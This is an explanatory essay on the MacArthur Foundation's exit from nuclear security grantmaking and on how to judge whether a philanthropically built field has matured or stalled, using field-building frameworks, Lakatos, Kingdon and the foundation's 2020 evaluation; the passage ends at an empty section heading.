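# The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security funding, and how to tell whether a funder-built field has matured or stalled

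## MacArthur's nuclear program and the decision to end it

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation is a private foundation in Chicago that for almost four decades paid for research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy aimed at reducing the risk of nuclear war. By 2020 it was the largest private funder of such work. In February 2021 it announced that it would stop after a final round of grants worth about $30 million. Evaluators hired by the foundation found that the grantees produced useful work but that the program was not close to reaching its goals.

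MacArthur was leaving a community of experts that a handful of foundations had largely built. It isn't obvious how an outsider could tell whether such a community has matured enough to manage with less help or has stalled. The same question applies to other fields, such as AI safety, which also grew with money from a few philanthropic funders.

### The nuclear field outside government

Governments own nuclear weapons and sign the treaties that limit them. The nuclear field consists of the think tanks, university centers, advocacy groups and independent experts who try to influence those governments from outside. Much of their work is policy research, for example on what Japan could do with its surplus plutonium. They present the results to officials, who in the United States are often congressional staff. They also hold unofficial talks between experts from rival countries to keep communication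 open when official relations are bad. In a 2022 statement on the invasion of Ukraine, the MacArthur Foundation listed such backchannel dialogue as part of these groups' long-standing work.

This work can look odd. In 1987, for example, an early MacArthur grant paid for American scientists and environmentalists to travel on a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles so that the two sides could take measurements together. John Holdren, then a foundation board member, recalled the trip in its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* as a landmark in weapons monitoring and doubted that anyone else would have funded it.

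The field also trains people, some of whom go on to work in government. Bonnie Jenkins did research at Harvard with MacArthur support and later became the State Department's undersecretary for arms control and international security.

Almost none of this work has paying customers. Congressional aides do not pay for briefings, and a group that depended on a defense ministry's money would struggle to pass as its independent critic. The work therefore relies on donors, few of whom take an interest. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* put peace-related grants at less than 1 percent of overall giving. One small advocacy group published its own figures in 2021, in the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. It had a $1.6 million budget, the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff members, and $400,000 in general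 support from MacArthur. That support was a quarter of its budget if it covered a single year.

*Weapons-usable material* means highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and building a nuclear weapon requires one or the other. The MacArthur Foundation put the world's stock at nearly 2,000 tons in *Nuclear Challenges*, the announcement of its last nuclear program. Some of that stock is in existing warheads, and the rest would be enough for tens of thousands more. The number of warheads had fallen from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to just under 16,000 in 2015, but countries had not cut their stocks of material to match. Some civilian nuclear technology uses the same materials, so any plan to eliminate them involves energy policy as well as defense policy.

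The *nuclear regime* is the set of arrangements by which states limit nuclear weapons and materials. It has three principles: states without nuclear weapons do not acquire them (nonproliferation), states with them work towards giving them up (disarmament), and everyone may use nuclear energy peacefully. In *Nuclear Challenges*, the program's evaluators, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), took their definition from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures "around which actors' expectations converge." A regime includes habits as well as treaties, so it can weaken while every treaty remains in force if governments stop expecting one another to behave as before.

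### Four decades of grants

MacArthur's nuclear work began with *field-building*, which means making grants to create or strengthen a field's people, organizations, knowledge and funding, not only to pay for single projects. Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, led the creation of a peace and security program in 1984. He recruited Ruth Adams from the Pugwash Conferences, an international peace organization, as its first director. The program's stated aim was to draw new people and disciplines into a field that the foundation considered underfunded and underdeveloped.

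*Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* is an interview by two foundation staff members, Platz and Schlater, with Kennette Benedict, who later directed the program. Benedict recalled that after the Vietnam War many young people avoided international security because they were fed up with American policy, and the experts who remained thought mostly in terms of deterrence. MacArthur responded by funding fellowships at major universities, scholars elsewhere through the Social Science Research Council, and research and writing by journalists, activists and independent analysts. Wiesner hoped that graduate students would ask their seniors "rude questions."

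The foundation also funded institutions. By Benedict's account, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation was a tiny program when MacArthur began to support it. Harvard's Belfer Center received some of its first funding from MacArthur in 1984. Benedict also credits grantees with helping to originate Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American program of the 1990s that paid to dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. She is describing her own life's work, so she may overstate its influence. It is much easier to check that the money went to people and centers that still make up much of the field.

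The foundation's published totals for this funding are not interchangeable. The lowest, in the launch announcement, is more than $443 million in over 1,700 grants. It covers roughly the three decades before the new program and includes all funding for international peace and security, even an Asian security category that may include work unrelated to nuclear weapons. A later summary with the same title, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, gives $460 million for the same three decades and describes it as support for nuclear security "more broadly." The foundation does not explain the $17 million difference, which might reflect a slightly later cut-off date.

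The highest figure, more than $550 million since 1984, comes from the foundation's statement on Ukraine and roughly equals either earlier total plus the $100 million from the last program. In that statement, the figure covers all work on international peace and security, "a large portion" of which went to nonproliferation and nuclear risk. In *Four Decades*, though, the foundation gives about the same sum, spread over nearly 2,000 grants, as the total for its nuclear grantmaking. The broader reading seems safer. On that reading, nuclear work accounts for a large share of the $550 million, but the foundation has not quantified it.

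The grant count is much clearer for the last program. Gienapp and colleagues list 228 grants totaling $100.8 million to 88 organizations between October 2014 and June 2020. These include some grants from 2014 and 2015 that the board approved before it formally adopted the program.

### What a Big Bet is

Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014 and inherited 18 programs, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*. She wanted fewer, larger ones. In *Time For Change*, she promised "big bets that strive toward transformative change in areas of profound concern," and named criminal justice and climate as the first two, with a nuclear bet still under study. Nuclear weapons became the third bet, and corruption in Nigeria the fourth and last.

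A Big Bet is a large grant program with a deadline, aimed at transformative change on one problem. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *About Our Big Bets*, staff chose the problems by asking what it would take to achieve the goal, what would count as a sign of success, and whether a window of opportunity was opening or closing. Each bet also had a midpoint review.

A foundation that supports a field can be satisfied if its grantees do good work year after year, but a Big Bet is meant to achieve a specific result by a set date. If that result looks unlikely by then, good work by the grantees does not make the bet a success. The final goal of the nuclear bet was to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stocks. The staff set interim milestones of a stronger and more stable nuclear regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

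When the program appeared, Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes* described it as in many respects a repackaging of MacArthur's earlier grantmaking. That continuity mattered because thirty years of field-building were now part of a program with an end date, and MacArthur would end all its nuclear grants when it ended the program.

### From approval to closure

The board approved the nuclear Big Bet, named Nuclear Challenges, in December 2015, and the foundation launched it publicly in spring 2016. The timing looked reasonable because President Obama had spoken in 2009 of a world without nuclear weapons, and negotiations between 2010 and 2016 had led many countries to reduce or give up their weapons-usable material.

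After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the staff feared that his administration would damage the regime on which the plan relied. In 2017 the board endorsed putting more of the foundation's money into protecting that regime while continuing its work on weapons-usable material. Belcher, who directed the program at the time, wrote that grantees needed extra capacity because immediate threats were pulling experts away from longer projects. The foundation dropped some older work, including grants on security between India and Pakistan. Gienapp and colleagues note that the shift consisted mainly of more grants for the regime and did not significantly change the program's approaches or expected outcomes. Although the staff had recognized by 2017 that conditions had turned against the program, the milestones for 2025 and 2030 stayed the same.

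Gienapp's firm, the consultancy ORS Impact, began evaluating the program in November 2017. It gathered data for its main report between May 2019 and June 2020 and delivered the report in September 2020, while the foundation was reviewing the strategy. The evaluation assessed the strategy rather than the wider field, and the MacArthur Foundation stresses on its summary page that it was one of several inputs to the review.

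MacArthur made its decision at the end of 2020, according to two of its senior program officers, Kalionzes and Schlater. In their new year message, *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote only that the strategy was "evolving" and that they would soon share how they meant to support the field. Grantees learned of the decision in February 2021, when MacArthur emailed them and published the evaluation. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, which looked back on that year, the same three explained that they saw no *line of sight* to the goals within the Big Bet's timeframe. They took this term from the evaluators, and it meant that progress so far did not make the later outcomes clearly likely.

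The last round of grants, called the *capstone*, totaled about $30 million, and the foundation hoped it would leave the field stronger and more diverse. The foundation made its final grant decisions in June 2022 and published the last list of recipients that August. Payments ran until the end of 2023 and the funded projects until the middle of 2024, when the program closed, so some accounts date the exit to 2023 and others to 2024.

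John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, wrote in 2022 that all four Big Bets were approaching "planned endpoints" and that the foundation would not revive programs once they had ended (Palfrey, in *Changing with the World Around Us*). Yet the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) states in a footnote that the nuclear program ended earlier than originally planned, following the review of late 2020. These accounts can both be true, since every Big Bet was time-limited. But the time limit alone does not explain the exit, because the foundation chose to end this program early.

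### Three things an exit can mean

The simplest hopeful interpretation of a large funder's exit is that its grants have worked and the field can now support itself. On this view, the organizations have other income, experienced leaders, and younger people who want to join. If so, anyone checking a few years later should find that the groups have kept their staff and output, though even a healthy field might lose a few organizations.

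A funder may also leave because *the goal looks out of reach*, which was MacArthur's own explanation. That explanation concerns a particular goal by a particular date, and applying it to the whole field takes further argument. A weak field can miss a target because its ideas are poor or nobody in power listens, but a strong field can miss the same target for political reasons, since even excellent research cannot make two hostile governments sign an agreement. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the goal was ever realistic, whether a more modest one was available, and whether the grantees were getting closer to either. The Arms Control Association raised the second question in 2021, when it found it puzzling that the board had not turned to other nuclear goals with better prospects.

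The last possible reason is that *the funder's priorities have changed*. Presidents and boards change, and other causes start to look more urgent or a better fit. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation that never ends programs cannot change with the times or take on a more diverse set of grantees. That is a respectable reason to stop, but it is almost no evidence about the state of the nuclear field, which may not have changed at all. The relevant evidence is inside the foundation, in who was still there to argue for the program and where the money went next.

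More than one of these explanations could be true. A board that has already lost interest may find it easy to accept that a goal is out of reach, and a foundation that expects its grantees to survive may find it easier to act on new priorities. The public announcement could read much the same in each case, with thanks to the grantees and a final round of support. Judging which explanation mattered most for MacArthur therefore requires evidence from outside the announcement, starting with what happened to the grantees' budgets and how people without a stake in the decision assessed the program's chances.

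## Theories of what makes a field mature or stalled

Budgets and expert opinions can show whether a field is mature or stalled only after someone has defined those terms. Consultants to foundations, community organizers, a philosopher of science and a political scientist have each offered an account that could help. They disagree partly because they look at different aspects of a field: its *organizations*, meaning its people, institutions and money; its *ideas*, which may be getting better or going stale; and its *results* in the world, if any.

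### The Strong Field Framework

The James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, wanted to spread a type of high school program that combines college preparation with career training. It hired the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, to assess the people and organizations already working on it. Bridgespan developed a checklist for the job, which appeared in the James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009). It defines a field as a community that works towards a common goal using common approaches, and it has five elements:

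- *Shared identity:* people see themselves as members of the field, agree on what it is trying to do, and collaborate.
- *Standards of practice:* members have written down what good work looks like and train newcomers to do it.
- *Knowledge base:* researchers study the work, and credible evidence shows that it achieves its aims.
- *Leadership and grassroots support:* the field has influential leaders, exemplary organizations and the backing of the groups that matter to it.
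- *Funding and supporting policy:* money comes from organized sources, and laws and regulations help the work along.

For a quick assessment, the guide suggests 10 to 15 interviews and a reading of existing research. For a thorough one, it suggests 25 to 50 interviews, including some with the field's critics. The result is a list of strengths and weaknesses under each heading, with no total score or pass mark. In California, Bridgespan interviewed more than 60 people and judged the field to be at an early stage. People in the field could all state its goal but disagreed about definitions, and few considered it their main field.

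Some of these elements are awkward to apply to other fields. The guide recommends drawing a field's boundaries as narrowly as possible, and rejects foster care as an example because people in it disagree too much. Shared identity then depends partly on where the assessor draws the boundary. A nuclear field would look fairly united if it included only arms control advocates, but not if it also included defenders of nuclear deterrence. Grassroots support is optional, since a footnote names conflict resolution as a field that succeeded without it. The assessor therefore has to decide whether nuclear experts, who mostly try to persuade officials, need public support.

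The knowledge base is the hardest element to carry over to nuclear security. For 15 years, researchers followed students who had applied to nine forerunners of the Californian program and been admitted or rejected at random. Because countries can't be randomly assigned to arms talks, an assessor without evidence of that quality may fall back on counting reports and conferences, which measures activity but gives little indication of whether the field's conclusions are correct.

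### Phases of a field

A checklist describes a field at one moment. In *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020), published eleven years later, another Bridgespan team tried to describe how fields develop. They studied more than 35 fields, including tobacco cessation and polio eradication, interviewed over 30 leaders, and concluded that fields pass through three phases. In the *emerging* phase, successes are scattered and solve only a small part of the problem. In the *forming* phase, successes come more consistently as groups coordinate. In the *evolving and sustaining* phase, a field can change conditions for a whole population and keep the gains when circumstances shift.

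Farnham and colleagues also revised the checklist. Their version keeps the knowledge base and also covers a field's actors, common agenda, resources and infrastructure (the intermediaries and meetings that connect everyone else). They describe a mature field as one where the actors are varied but share an identity, the agenda is clear but open to change, and the money is sufficient and likely to last. Bridgespan (2026) now uses six characteristics and says that evaluators can measure field-building rigorously.

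Their fullest example is the prevention of unintended teenage pregnancy in the United States. Reproductive health groups did not treat it as a separate problem before 1996, when a national campaign started with a numerical target. By 2013 the rate had fallen to 43 pregnancies per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19, from 117 in 1990. Farnham and colleagues put the field in its last phase from 2016. But the rate peaked six years before the campaign began, and they mention research into whether changing social norms and the economy also contributed to the decline. If those causes explain much of it, the field reached the last phase partly through luck.

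The opposite error is more relevant to nuclear weapons. Because these phases are defined by impact, a field with excellent people but no agreements to show for their work still counts as emerging. Farnham and colleagues say that the phases have no fixed length, that some fields have been emerging for decades, and that political conditions are partly outside anyone's control. These caveats are sensible, but they leave "emerging" covering both a young field that is learning quickly and an old one that has stalled, and a departing funder would want to tell the two apart. They also exclude academic disciplines, so the scheme poorly fits the university centers that do much of the nuclear field's research.

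### The Two Loops

The Berkana Institute, an American nonprofit that works with community leaders, saw change differently. In *Using Emergence to Take Social Innovation to Scale*, Wheatley and Frieze (2006) begin with *networks*, which people join mainly for their own benefit. Some networks become *communities of practice*, whose members commit to one another and share what they learn with outsiders. Occasionally a *system of influence* appears, and methods from the fringe become the norm. Wheatley and Frieze say nobody can ever predict this last step.

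The Two Loops diagram adds the decline of the older system. Corrigan (2024) writes in *The two loops model of change, Part 3* that the diagram grew out of conversations among people in Berkana's network around 2000 and does not appear in the pamphlet. In Simon Fraser University's *Two Loop Model*, the upper loop stands for an existing system that rises, peaks and declines. Its stewards keep it healthy as long as they can, and later someone has to provide "hospice care" so that it ends with little damage and its lessons survive. The lower loop begins with people who leave the old system to try something new. They usually fail if they stay isolated, but if they find one another, people and money may eventually move to them.

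The Two Loops model is a useful correction to simply counting organizations. If an old institute closes and several younger groups take on its staff and lessons, the number of senior institutions falls, although the field may be in better shape. The evaluators of MacArthur's last grants used the model alongside the Strong Field Framework for roughly this reason, since foundation staff had designed those grants to support both new ideas and old institutions.

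The model is a weak test, though. It has no measurements and no threshold at which a system counts as declining. An assessor who applied it to nuclear policy would first have to choose what belongs on the upper loop. That could be the established think tanks or the treaties they defend, and the treaties might collapse while the think tanks prospered. The absence of a new system proves nothing either, because its arrival is unpredictable. Wheatley and Frieze even claim that emergence is the only way change really happens, which is hard to reconcile with treaties that a few governments negotiate from the top.

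Some of the people who helped create the diagram write in New Stories' *Two Loops* that it "really isn't a theory of change" and call it a map for thinking about where one's work fits. Corrigan, a facilitator, tapes it to the floor and asks people to stand where they think they are, as he has done with members of the United Church of Canada, whose membership peaked in the 1960s. The exercise may start a good conversation, but it shows people's opinions about the system.

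### Progressive and degenerating research programmes

These frameworks do little to distinguish a field whose ideas are improving from one that repeats itself. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, worked on a version of that problem in science. His colleague Karl Popper had argued that scientists should specify in advance what observation would refute their theory. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected that good scientists often rightly keep a theory that facts contradict. Newton's theory, for example, could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it.

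Lakatos therefore judged whole *research programmes*. A programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims, surrounded by a *protective belt* of assumptions that scientists may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of a planet that strays from its expected orbit. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and looks for another body that might be pulling on the planet.

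A programme is *progressive* if each repaired version predicts something unexpected and at least some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on time after both men had died. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters adjust the belt only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialized society and came up with an explanation after it happened in Russia.

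Suppose the hard core of arms control thinking is the claim that negotiated limits make nuclear war less likely. When a treaty collapses, its supporters may keep that claim and blame weak inspections. Lakatos would accept this revision. Their research programme would be progressive if they used the revised account to predict which other treaties were in danger before anyone else noticed, and those treaties then ran into trouble. It would be degenerating if they explained each collapse separately after it happened. Experts could continue that way for decades with plenty of funding and well-attended conferences.

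One objection is that a policy field isn't a research programme. Supporters of deterrence and people who want to abolish nuclear weapons may work at the same think tank, but they do not share a hard core. Policy experts also want to change events, which makes their predictions hard to test. If an analyst warns that a faulty alarm could start a war and the government fixes the alarm, no later event will confirm the warning the way the comet's return confirmed Halley's prediction. Officials can also ignore a correct recommendation.

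The objection seems right about the field as a whole, but it is less convincing about particular claims within it, such as the claim that sanctions bring a certain kind of government to the negotiating table. People can check the implications of such claims, and rival schools can compare their records. A foundation's plan also contains predictions. When MacArthur's staff saw in 2017 that politics had turned against their program, they kept its milestones for 2025 and 2030. That looks stubborn, but it left the plan open to failure, which Lakatos would have preferred to quietly rewriting the goals.

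Even good evidence that a field is degenerating would not imply that a funder should leave. Lakatos rejected what he called "instant rationality" and thought that a new programme might need decades before it produced anything. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published. Lakatos also considered it honest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to rescue it, as long as the record of its failures remained public. He held that a theory is refuted only when there is a better one, so a critic who calls the nuclear field's ideas stale ought to say whose ideas have done better.

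### Policy windows

Good ideas still need officials who are willing to act on them. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore some proposals for years and then suddenly adopt them. He distinguished the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists work out, and the state of politics, such as the public mood or a change of government. These mostly develop separately. When they come together, often after a crisis or an election, a *policy window* opens and advocates can win changes that were out of reach a year earlier.

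Policy windows tend to close quickly, so a group that starts its research when one opens is probably too late. Policy experts spend much of their careers preparing proposals and making them familiar to officials who cannot yet use them, and those years can look like failure to a funder.

Farnham and colleagues found something similar in their own cases. They credit the Black Lives Matter movement with advancing bail reform by drawing public attention to the injustice of money bail. They advise funders to prepare the ground and be ready for what they call "moments in time." In 2004, voters in 13 states banned same-sex marriage. The next year, two foundations brought together 26 leaders of gay rights organizations, and the movement produced a plan to win marriage nationwide within 15 to 25 years. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Anyone judging the movement by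 its results in 2005 would have concluded that it had failed. However, this case was chosen because it succeeded, and some campaigns that never won anything must have had good plans too.

One weakness of Kingdon's account is that windows are much easier to recognize afterwards. If people call something a window only when the policy changed, no field ever misses one and every failure is blamed on politics. To avoid this, an assessor has to define windows by something other than success. These could include the election of a president who campaigned on arms control, or the approaching expiry of a treaty, which is often known years ahead.

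### Organizations, ideas and results

The Strong Field Framework mainly covers organizations, Lakatos's theory covers ideas, and Bridgespan's phases cover results. Kingdon offers a reason why a field with good organizations and ideas may still lack results. The categories overlap somewhat, since the Strong Field Framework also includes a field's knowledge base, but they are distinct enough that a field can do well in one and badly in another.

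MacArthur and four other funders launched N Square to bring technologists, designers and filmmakers into nuclear work. N Square's *After Eight* (2023) separates near-term outcomes, such as a larger network and more skilled members, from longer-term impact, which includes a reduced nuclear threat. After eight years, N Square counted 122 fellows and 337 active members of its online network. The same document describes nuclear dangers as "at a new zenith." The network could grow while the danger rose, and N Square never claimed the expertise to affect proliferation directly. But neither the headcount nor the level of danger shows whether the fellows' ideas were better than those of the experts they joined. Finding out would require studying the projects and following what became of them.

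Organizational growth is particularly poor evidence of intellectual maturity because money can buy it directly. A foundation can double the number of fellowships in a year. It can also pay ten groups to make the same proposal, and under the Strong Field Framework their agreement would look like a strength. For Lakatos, agreement alone does not make a theory scientifically valuable, and a theory that nobody believes may still have scientific value. It is just as possible for a handful of scholars to have the best account of how nuclear crises escalate but lose their funding before any official needs it.

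Results can also mislead. Wheatley and Frieze cite the end of the Soviet Union as a change that nobody had managed to bring about through diplomacy or strategy. They may be underrating diplomacy, but an arms control group active in 1991 could point to impressive developments whether or not it had contributed to them.

### What five years without success can show

MacArthur decided to end its nuclear program about five years after its board approved it. A hypothetical example shows roughly how much five years without a breakthrough should lower anyone's opinion of a field.

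Suppose a field is either *capable*, meaning it wins an agreement whenever a window opens, or *stalled*, meaning it never does. A window opens with a 10 percent chance each year, independently of other years and of anything the field does. An observer can see agreements but not windows, and initially considers the two possibilities equally likely.

A capable field gets through five years without a window, and so without an agreement, with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A stalled field is certain to have no agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

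P(capable | no agreement) = (0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.37

In a group of 100 capable fields and 100 stalled ones, about 59 of the capable fields and all of the stalled ones would have no agreement after five years. Of those 159 fields, 59 would be capable, or about 37 percent. Five years without an agreement therefore lowers the probability that a field is capable from 50 percent to 37 percent, which is weak grounds for closing a program.

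The answer changes sharply if windows are more common.

| Chance of a window each year | Chance that a capable field has no agreement after five years | Probability of "capable" after five empty years | Empty years needed to bring "capable" below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 37% | 28 |
| 30% | 17% | 14% | 9 |

If there is a 30 percent chance each year that politics allows a nuclear agreement, five years without one are strong evidence against the field. Two people could therefore agree about everything the grantees did and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about that chance, and only the historical record can narrow their disagreement.

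The result depends on the other assumptions too. Real fields miss some of their chances, and if a capable field won only half the time, the 37 percent probability that this field is capable would rise to 44 percent. Political conditions tend to last. If one political climate, with a 10 percent chance of being favorable, lasted all five years, those years would count as a single trial and the probability would be 47 percent. Someone who started out 80 percent confident in the field would be 70 percent confident after five years without an agreement at the lower window rate, and 40 percent confident at the higher one. The example also counts only agreements as success, so a field that spent five years saving an existing treaty would get no credit.

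The least realistic assumption may be that the observer cannot see the windows. If the observer knew that no window had opened, the odds would stay at 50 percent however many years passed, because capable and stalled fields would have identical records. If the observer saw a window open and the field won nothing, the field would have to be stalled under these rules. With a real field, an observer could learn more by closely examining one missed opportunity, including what the field's experts had ready and whether officials asked for it, than by waiting several more years.

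## The 2020 evaluation of the nuclear strategy

The consultants who evaluated MacArthur's program looked closely at individual opportunities, asking experts and officials what the grantees had ready when governments were deciding what to do with nuclear materials, and whether anyone had used it. But the foundation mainly wanted to know about its plan. It lists three questions for the evaluators: whether progress so far pointed towards the goals for 2025 and 2030, whether the plan was good enough to reach them, and whether outside conditions would offer opportunities in time. The answers are only indirect evidence about the state of the nuclear field.

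### The theory of change

A *theory of change* is a program's written account of how its grants should lead, step by step, to its goal. MacArthur's started with the grantees, who would analyze policy, propose solutions, bring together experts and officials from different countries, and build their own capacity, for example through communications training. In the short term, staff expected this work to produce credible proposals, better informed officials and open lines of communication between rival governments. These results would help bring about the stable regime the program sought by 2025, which would make possible the 2030 agreement and the end of production and stocks.

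Alongside the work on the regime, grantees tried to change the *fuel cycle* in particular countries, meaning how those countries produced, stored and disposed of nuclear material. The staff reasoned a global agreement would be more likely if countries such as Japan had already begun to reduce their stocks.

The program had five parts. One covered the United States, including Congress and relations with Russia, and another covered Iran and North Korea. A third covered tensions between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The other two covered the global fuel cycle and the "threshold countries," American allies that have not sought nuclear weapons but might if they stopped trusting the United States to defend them.

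The 2025 date depended on the 2020 American presidential election. According to Gienapp and colleagues, the staff assumed that if a supportive president won, stabilizing the regime would take the entire term. That term would end in January 2025, so even then the plan left no time for delays.

The theory also reached foundation leaders only in March 2019, more than three years after the board had approved Nuclear Challenges. The evaluators started gathering data that May, so they were comparing several years of grants with a plan that the foundation had just finished writing down.

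### Grades of result and line of sight

The evaluators graded results using categories from Liz Ruedy, the director of evaluation at Democracy Fund, an American foundation. In the foundation's *Six Models for Understanding Impact* (2018), Ruedy argued that a program can succeed without producing a measurable improvement. She called a result *transformative* if it turns a trend for the better, *stabilizing* if it keeps a situation from getting worse, and *palliative* if it slows a decline, perhaps to buy time for a better solution. Stabilizing work looks useless, and palliative work can even look harmful, unless one compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

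Gienapp's team assigned an expected grade to each of the program's ten components. They expected transformative results from the work with Congress and the three components on the fuel cycle. From the other six, including those on Russia, Iran and North Korea, they expected prevention, stability or a slower decline. Those results could have been enough if the regime had remained stable enough for progress on materials, as staff thought it was in 2015. Once the regime was weakening, grants that slowed its decline could not reverse it, and the plan did not explain what would restore the regime.

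Ruedy also described an *opportunistic* model, which the evaluators did not assign to any component. In this model, a program does preparatory work for years with little visible effect, until outside conditions change and results improve sharply. Advocacy campaigns often follow this pattern, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. An assessor who expected it would not have been surprised by five years of flat results and would have paid more attention to how well prepared the grantees were.

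The main test, *line of sight*, was a forecast. It required "a clear likelihood" that the program would achieve its later outcomes, and the first deadline was still more than four years away when data collection ended in June 2020.

The evaluators did not say what probability would count as a clear likelihood, but any such standard is hard to meet when success depends on a long chain of steps. Suppose the grants were certain to produce informed officials, and each of the three later steps (a stable regime, an agreement, and the elimination of stocks) had an even chance if the one before it succeeded. The chance of completing all three would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13 percent. That is not a clear likelihood, but some donors would pay $100 million for a 13 percent chance of eliminating the materials for nuclear weapons. A program can therefore fail this test and still be worth funding.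 MacArthur, however, had chosen a stricter standard. Its *A Case Story* (2020), an account of how the foundation uses evaluation, describes a Big Bet as seeking a "time-limited, achievable solution to a problem."

### How the evaluators gathered evidence

ORS Impact had evaluated a nuclear grant program before, in *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), but its staff were not nuclear specialists, and they thanked grantees for being "patient with the limits of our nuclear knowledge." They relied heavily on interviews. The numbers are in the methods annex, published as the MacArthur Foundation's *Measurement Approaches* (2021).

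| Group | People approached or identified | People interviewed | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 85 | 77 | 87 |
| Fellows placed in Congress with MacArthur money | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| American and European officials | 40 | 21 | 21 |
| Outside experts | 41 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 182 | 136 | 146 |

More than two thirds of the interviews were with grantees or fellows, and the evaluators acknowledge in the annex that both had a motive to overstate their influence, since they wanted the funding to continue. Interviews with officials were an imperfect check on this, because the evaluators found the officials mainly by asking grantees for names, and grantees could decline to name anyone if it might harm a relationship. An official who thought a grantee's work worthless was unlikely to be named. The evaluators interviewed no government officials from outside the West, so they had no direct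 testimony from the governments of Russia, Iran or Japan about what had persuaded them.

The sample covered especially little work on Russia, even though the United States and Russia held about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material. Fewer than five grantees worked mainly on US-Russia relations, and the evaluators had to leave out two because MacArthur's policy prohibited contact with organizations based in Russia.

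In April 2020 the evaluators also surveyed all 118 individual grantees, and 53 answered the questions about long-term outcomes. Only 12 of 35 answered the questions about American weapons policy. According to the MacArthur Foundation's annex, the low response rates limited what the survey could show. Four focus groups with about 30 grantees added some detail on Iran, North Korea and the tensions between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

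Two subcontractors studied Congress without relying on anyone's memory. Protagonist, an analytics firm, collected posts from more than 700 official Twitter accounts of members and committees between January 2016 and November 2019 to measure how often they discussed nuclear issues and which positions they took. Foreign Policy for America built a legislative scorecard covering six Congresses. It coded nuclear bills as consistent or inconsistent with disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful use, then scored each legislator by how often their votes and co-sponsorships agreed with those principles. It excluded bills that fit neither category from the scores.

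Both methods have limits. Politicians choose what to post with an audience in mind, and a scorecard that counts only votes and co-sponsorships won't show that a senator privately persuaded a colleague to drop a dangerous amendment. But anyone can check a vote, so this evidence is more useful than another interview with a grantee about its own success.

MacArthur's staff reviewed the interview questions, had a say in whom the evaluators interviewed, and commented on early findings. The foundation calls its evaluators "critical friends" and wants them to be independent of a program but invested in its success. This closeness might have softened the criticism, but the verdict was still unfavorable. Gienapp's team wrote that it sought a "mosaic of truths" from several valid perspectives. Without a comparison group, the team looked for themes that recurred in different kinds of evidence.

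### Results in Congress

Starting in 2017, MacArthur paid for 18 fellows to work in Congress, nine in each chamber, through a program at George Washington University. According to the evaluation, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate during the 116th Congress, which began in 2019.

This may reflect the hosts' existing interests more than the fellows' influence. A senator who plans to write nuclear legislation has a good reason to accept a free nuclear expert. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether hosts would have pursued such measures anyway. They did not report how each senator's record changed after hosting, or how hosts compared with senators who had applied for a fellow and not received one. Either comparison would have helped.

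It is also unclear how the evaluators knew what the host offices thought. They write in the main report that members and staff, including some who had hosted fellows, reported knowing more about nuclear issues, but they write in the annex that they could not speak to host members or their staff. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the claim that fellows made their hosts better informed calls for some caution.

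Other evidence of influence was more specific. One grantee knew the work had been effective "when they lift my language and write it into law," and another counted at least six of the group's longstanding aims in the House version of a defense bill. Grantees also helped legislators block measures, including new sanctions on Iran. These claims come from the grantees themselves, but an outsider could check a bill for borrowed wording.

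Nuclear issues made up less than 1 percent of what members of Congress discussed in public between 2016 and 2019, measured mainly through Twitter. The number of members who discussed them often and consistently rose from 17 to 27, but most of that group took positions that did not support the regime. Only 11 members qualified as champions of its principles. The evaluators found no sign that the partisan divide had narrowed.

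Some officials also thought that grantees misunderstood what drives legislators' decisions, or delivered recommendations at the wrong point in the congressional calendar. This criticism is more serious than a lack of legislative victories, because groups that prepare proposals for a brief opportunity need to know when it will come. The timetable for a defense bill is much easier to predict than an international crisis.

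### Results on plutonium and uranium

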